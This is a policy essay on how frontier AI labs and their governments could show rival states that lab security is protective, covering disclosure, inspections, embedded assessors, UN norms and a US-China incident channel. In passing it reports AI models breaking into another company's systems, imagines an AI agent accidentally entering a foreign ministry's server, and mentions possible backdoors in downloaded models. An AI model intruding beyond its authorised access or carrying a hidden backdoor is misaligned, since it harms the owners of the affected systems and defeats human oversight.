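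How much a defence contract raises a rival's suspicion of a lab depends on how suspicious the rival already was. Suppose that labs that help spy agencies have a known defence contract with probability 0.8, and other labs with probability 0.5, since many contracts cover office work. By Bayes' rule, news of a contract raises the rival's probability that the lab helps spy agencies from 0.5 to 0.62, or from 0.9 to 0.94. A credible report that the lab has engineers inside the NSA is stronger evidence. If such a report is ten times as likely to appear about a lab that helps as about one that doesn't, it raises the same two starting probabilities to 0.91 and 0.99.

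On these invented numbers, the objection mostly holds for a hostile government but not for an undecided one. China's security ministry would probably have suspected Anthropic without the news reports. European governments might learn more from them, because they are allies who could host a lab's data centres or buy its services. Just Security reports that European allies, largely left out of the first release of Mythos, were already asking why a private American company was making decisions that affected their national security.

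### How Americans read Chinese labs

Americans often judge Chinese labs by their ties to the state. They talk about this much more openly than Chinese officials talk about American labs' security. The joint American advisory on distillation raised the suspicion that Beijing knew about the copying, and Chhabra calls it industrial espionage. He estimates that American labs are six to nine months ahead and that their lead could be around 18 months without the copying.

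Many Chinese labs let anyone download their best models for free, and Chhabra and Baker explain these low prices differently. Chhabra sees a familiar pattern of state subsidies meant to capture a market and drive out competitors. Baker starts with business reasons, such as that a company like Alibaba may give a model away to attract customers to its other services, while smaller labs can charge for running theirs for customers. She also thinks the free models serve a national strategy of gaining market share. Chhabra and Baker both work for companies that compete with these labs, so they have an interest in drawing attention to the state's role.

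If Americans can see state strategy in a Chinese AI model that anyone can download for free, Chinese officials can easily see it in a guarded American lab. But Kot found that Washington has eased its export controls when Chinese firms looked more independent, so Beijing might also distinguish between American labs if it could see real differences.

Sherman argues against judging models by country of origin alone. He accepts that a Chinese model could contain a backdoor, but points out that a ban would have stopped Hugging Face from using GLM 5.2 to defend itself against an American model. A company can run a downloaded model on its own computers and watch what it does. This may not reveal a well-hidden backdoor, but it gives the company evidence beyond its opinion of the Chinese state. Beijing can't inspect an American lab's air-gapped building in this way, so the lab's reputation and contracts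 matter more.

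## How could a lab show a rival that its security is only protective?

Buchanan ends *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* with three remedies, which Slayton summarised in *Roundtable 10-6*, the H-Diplo roundtable on the book (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018). States should strengthen their basic defences, the most capable states should build trust with each other, and each should send costly signals, meaning acts that a state with hostile plans would be unwilling to take. Buchanan's examples of costly signals are enabling stronger encryption and disclosing software flaws instead of keeping them for attacks.

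A lab can strengthen its own defences and disclose the flaws it finds, but only its government can negotiate with a rival or tell an intelligence agency to stay out of the rival's networks. Buchanan offers little guidance on negotiating. A Modern War Institute review, *Ben Buchanan, The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, points out that he gives few details on how states might build trust, beyond a short list that includes better crisis communication.

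### Defences that help everyone

Better defences can ease the dilemma even if the rival believes nothing the lab says. In the Defense One interview *Writing the Rules of Cyberwar*, Buchanan said that if firewalls could stop every intrusion, the United States wouldn't need to break into Chinese networks to protect itself. He thought this was a long way off. But defences don't have to be perfect to help, because most successful intrusions use known flaws that the owner could have fixed.

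Some defensive work also protects the rival. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Such a proof shows mathematically that a program can never fail in a particular way. In some cases, Claude had to patch bugs before the proof could succeed. Anthropic did the work with a partner, Theorem. This kind of work used to be extremely slow, and verifying one small operating system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years.

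An engineer in Beijing can run the proof checker and confirm the result without trusting Anthropic. Few other signals have this advantage, but the result is narrow. One of the proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for a certain type of chip can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It is not evidence of what Anthropic's engineers do at the NSA.

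Disclosing a flaw is evidence of protective intent because the fix takes the flaw away from every attacker, including the discloser's own spy agency. But the share of flaws an agency discloses is a poor guide to its intentions. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. An agency that finds 200 flaws a year and needs ten for its operations could disclose 190, or 95%, and keep the ten most useful.

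A rival learns more from which software flaws an intelligence agency reports for repair instead of keeping for its own use. In January 2020, the NSA told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checks digital certificates, which NSA hackers could have used. AI probably makes such reports weaker evidence of protective intent, because an agency whose models can find another flaw within days loses very little by reporting one. The fix still makes the rival's computers safer, whatever the agency's motive.

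### Why restraint is hard to see

A lab can't prove that it has never entered anyone else's system, because a rival that finds no intruders can't tell whether the lab is restrained or just skilful at avoiding detection. Slayton notes that Buchanan doubts whether unilateral restraint, defensive doctrines or arms control can ease the cybersecurity dilemma, although his last chapters recommend signals of peaceful intent.

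A government can reveal an intrusion into a rival's systems whenever it likes, but it has no way to show that it hasn't made one. After Russia interfered in the 2016 election, the Obama administration reportedly approved an operation to plant code in sensitive Russian systems, and it wanted Moscow to find the code. Defense One uses this case to show how a move that looks defensive in Washington can look offensive in Moscow.

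A long record with no exposed spying is weak evidence that a lab's security is only protective. Security firms and academics in many countries look for state hackers and publish what they find, including operations that probably cost tens of millions of dollars. Suppose a long-running operation has a 20% chance of exposure each year. It would have about a 33% chance of staying hidden for five years and an 11% chance of staying hidden for ten. But the frontier labs are young, a careful agency would be less likely to be exposed, and past restraint doesn't rule out spying next year.

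The other options are meant to produce evidence sooner. No published source seems to compare them for AI labs, so the judgements in this table are inferences.

| Option | What a rival learns | What it costs in security | Could a hostile state fake it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the security standard | Which protective measures to expect | Little, if the lab keeps its exact set-up secret | Yes, easily |
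| Promising not to enter others' systems | Where the lab says it will stop | Evidence that exists only on attackers' servers | Yes, until someone catches it |
| Separating defensive staff from offensive contracts | Who does which work | Defenders learn less from people who attack | Partly, because staff can still talk in private |
| Outside assessors | What they see and may report | More people with access, whom spies could recruit | Partly, by doing the hostile work elsewhere |
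| Inspections that keep secrets | Whether one narrow claim is true | Foreign equipment on or near the lab's network | Hardly, but it could work around the claim |
| UN norms | What a government says it accepts | Almost nothing | Yes |
| Incident channel | A government's account of one event | It may reveal a weakness or a theft | Yes, at some risk to its credibility |

### Standards, promises and separate staff

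The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is public, so a foreign analyst who sees a windowless, shielded building can look up why a lab would want one. Publishing such a standard helps thieves only slightly, because it describes general requirements and leaves out passwords, floor plans and suppliers. But a hostile state could follow the same standard and also run a hacking team. A standard would be more informative if it also covered measures that reach outside the lab, for example by requiring the lab to record every access to a computer it doesn't own and show the records to an auditor.

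A lab's promise not to break into other people's systems used to be a weak signal, because American law already forbade almost all such break-ins. The August 2026 memorandum lets approved companies hack foreign criminals, so labs now have a legal option they can turn down. A lab could promise not to join the programme, not to share what it learns from threat hunting with companies that do, and not to ask an intelligence agency to break in on its behalf. The last promise would matter most, because an intelligence agency is the most likely intruder.

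In 2018 Microsoft, Facebook and 32 other companies made a similar promise in the Cybersecurity Tech Accord not to help governments launch cyberattacks on "innocent citizens and enterprises". That wording made it easy to dispute who counted as innocent. AI labs have an extra problem, because their models can attack others even when staff mean to keep the promise, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. So a lab should also promise to report such accidents quickly.

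In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping each promised that his government would not hack to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The security firm FireEye reported the following year that break-ins by Chinese groups had dropped sharply, but the drop had begun more than a year before the promise. In 2018 a senior NSA official said that China was violating the promise. Still, it was easier to check than most promises between governments, because the victims were companies that could find the intruders and say so publicly. It didn't cover ordinary spying, which would include a break-in to protect model weights.

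Separating staff would change what a rival can observe. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe describe how nuclear missiles came to look different from space rockets. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed both in much the same way. By the 1970s the military had put its missiles in hardened underground silos to survive an attack, while civilian agencies kept liquid-fuelled rockets above ground to carry heavier loads. These changes made the two easy to tell apart, although that wasn't the aim.

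A lab could put its work for hackers in a separate company, with its own staff, building and network. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that running military AI on isolated networks with distinct hardware could leave signs that monitors would detect. They want to distinguish military from civilian AI, but a similar separation could help a rival tell a lab's guards from its government's spies.

The American government has done the opposite with its own hackers. In December 2013 a panel appointed by President Obama recommended moving the NSA's defensive arm into a separate agency. The NSA instead merged its defensive and spying arms in 2016, partly because each learns from the other. A lab that separated the two kinds of work would lose some of that knowledge. It also couldn't separate the model itself, since engineers in both companies might adapt the same one. A rival would therefore learn more from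 the separation about the lab's vetting files and network logs than about how its government uses the model.

### Letting outsiders look

Two frontier labs have recently let outsiders work inside them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access much like an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

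The assessors mainly study the risks of the models, and nobody seems to have asked them to check whether the labs break into foreign computers. Someone with an employee's access would have a fair chance of noticing a team that did. But Beijing might not believe the assessors, because they are Western organisations working on terms agreed with the labs. They also probably couldn't see classified work at the NSA, where Anthropic reportedly has engineers.

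Redactions can remove the most persuasive evidence. In November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. A lab would be at least as cautious about a report on its security, since thieves could use it.

*AI Security Priorities* calls for standard ways to audit the security of AI companies. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells such audits. A rival would want to know who pays the auditor, and would probably trust an auditor from a neutral country more. It might trust its own inspectors most, but the lab would be least willing to let them in.

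Extra people also give spies more targets. In the earlier invented example, a foreign service had an 18% chance of recruiting at least one of the 20 employees with access to the weights. Giving six assessors the same access would raise that to 23%. The lab could avoid most of the added risk by not giving assessors access to the weights, since they wouldn't need it to check whether anyone hacks foreign servers.

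Vaynman and Volpe are pessimistic about inspections. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about the rest of a country's armed forces, but checking limits on AI would probably expose algorithms, training data and plans for using them. Their argument is strongest for agreements that limit AI itself, because a lab that only wants to show that a particular building isn't used for break-ins would need to reveal less.

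Nuclear scientists have worked on inspections that reveal almost nothing. In a method that a team at Princeton published in 2014, the owner of a warhead sets each neutron detector to a secret starting count, chosen so that a genuine warhead brings every detector to the same agreed total. The inspector sees the total, which reveals nothing about the design. A fake would usually produce a different total. To stop the owner from adjusting the counts to suit a fake, the inspector decides at random which detectors to use on which object. An owner who cheats then has a one in two chance of passing one test and about a one in a thousand chance of passing ten.

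A lab could borrow the idea for its network connections:

1. Inspectors count the cables that leave the building and put a recorder on each.
2. Every day the recorder stores an encrypted log of the addresses contacted, and publishes a short fingerprint of it that would no longer match if anyone changed the log.
3. At the end of the year the inspectors pick some days at random. The lab unlocks those logs, and software that both sides have examined reports only whether the addresses were all on an agreed list.

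If the lab had broken into foreign computers on five days of the year, opening 30 daily logs at random would have a 35% chance of catching it, and opening 100 would have an 80% chance. Strict inward security could make this kind of inspection much easier, because an air-gapped site has far fewer routes for data to leave than an ordinary office. Each side would worry that the other had tampered with the recorders. The bigger weakness is that a hostile lab could do its hacking from another building or leave it to an intelligence agency. No lab seems to have tried an inspection like this.

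### What governments can tell each other

In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. Among other things, states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure, and they should encourage people to report software flaws responsibly. They also should not attack another country's authorised computer emergency response teams or use their own for attacks.

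The rule about emergency teams fits the labs best, because it treats defenders rather like medics in a war. A government could name a lab's security staff as an authorised team and so commit itself not to use them for attacks. But governments can accept the norms and still ignore them. In December 2015, five months after the experts reported, hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. The norms also don't clearly forbid spying, so an operation like the NSA's against Chinese hackers might break none of them.

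The newest option is a direct line between the US and Chinese governments. After the September 2026 summit, both governments said in nearly identical statements that they would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. The governments were still developing the channel on 12 November, when EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* reported that the channel would cover serious incidents involving each country's models.

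The most detailed public design predates the deal. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, proposes a voluntary channel between civilian agencies for sharing only technical facts about malfunctions, loss of control and the theft of model weights by criminals or other non-state groups. The channel would exclude clearly hostile acts by states and arguments over who was responsible. These limits make it easier to agree on, but they rule out the case where one government finds another's hackers in its network, which most closely resembles Buchanan's dilemma.

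The channel could still prevent some break-ins. If a gang stole an American lab's weights and kept them on a Chinese server, Washington could ask Beijing to seize the server instead of having the NSA break into it. Asking would be risky, because Beijing would learn where to find a copy of the weights.

A warning through the channel could also make it easier to believe that an intrusion was an accident. If an American lab's AI agent accidentally entered a Chinese ministry's server and Washington reported it before anyone in Beijing noticed, Washington would be giving up access that a spy would want to keep. A spy agency could still report a few worthless intrusions to build trust. Governments also don't like admitting mistakes. Syria's internet went down in 2012, and Edward Snowden later said American spies had caused the outage by accident. Buchanan told Defense One that it was hard to know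 whether Snowden's claim was true.

A hotline is also useless if nobody answers. Elmgren and Koh note that American calls to Beijing went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001. A call on the existing military line requires 48 hours' notice. Elmgren and Koh recommend regular exchanges in quiet times to keep the new channel working. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would add shared definitions of an incident and a joint review after each one. The reviews might build more trust than the calls, because each side could compare what the other had said at the time with what it learned later.

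### Reassurance and threats

Reassurance won't stop a rival that wants the weights. *AI Security Priorities* argues that the US government should warn other states in advance that stealing weights or attacking AI infrastructure will have consequences, such as economic sanctions. Because private companies own the models and the government has made no clear commitment to protect them, a rival may think theft is worth the risk. If the government waits for a theft before deciding how to respond, it may face escalation without having had the chance to deter the theft. The proposal combines a detailed, largely classified policy with a short public statement that is deliberately less specific.

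Good defences make such threats easier to use. As an invented example, suppose a stolen model is worth 10 units to a rival and an attempt succeeds half the time, so an attempt is worth 5 units on average. Suppose too that Washington identifies the culprit and carries out its threat with probability 0.3, whether or not the theft succeeds. The penalty must then be about 17 units to make the attempt unattractive. If better security cuts the chance of success to one in ten, a penalty of just over 3 units is enough. A rival can also more easily believe that Washington would impose a smaller penalty.

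Deterring a rival can conflict with reassuring it. Karl Mueller, a RAND strategist writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, observes that a state can't be as well protected as possible and also reassure its rival by staying vulnerable. He adds that punishing an attacker by force requires the ability to attack, which can itself create a security dilemma. Mueller thinks many ways of making AI projects more resilient threaten nobody, and that being able to identify attackers is "unequivocally desirable". The second claim seems too strong, because identifying attackers can involve spying on them. The NSA learned a great deal about the Chinese hackers targeting it by breaking into their computers, so a government that needs proof before it can punish a theft has another reason to break in.

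*AI Security Priorities* warns about the security dilemma. If Washington publicly calls AI systems strategic assets, it could draw attention to their value and vulnerability, and so tempt a rival to attack. This differs from Jervis's problem, in which the rival responds out of fear. Mueller expects fear to matter too, and advises the leader in the AI race not to exaggerate what advanced AI could do for its military.

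How frightening the threat is depends largely on the penalty. Washington can impose sanctions without breaking into Chinese computers. If it threatened to disable Chinese data centres instead, its hackers would probably have to break in beforehand, which would recreate Buchanan's dilemma. Because the detailed policy would be classified, Beijing couldn't confirm that Washington planned nothing worse than sanctions.
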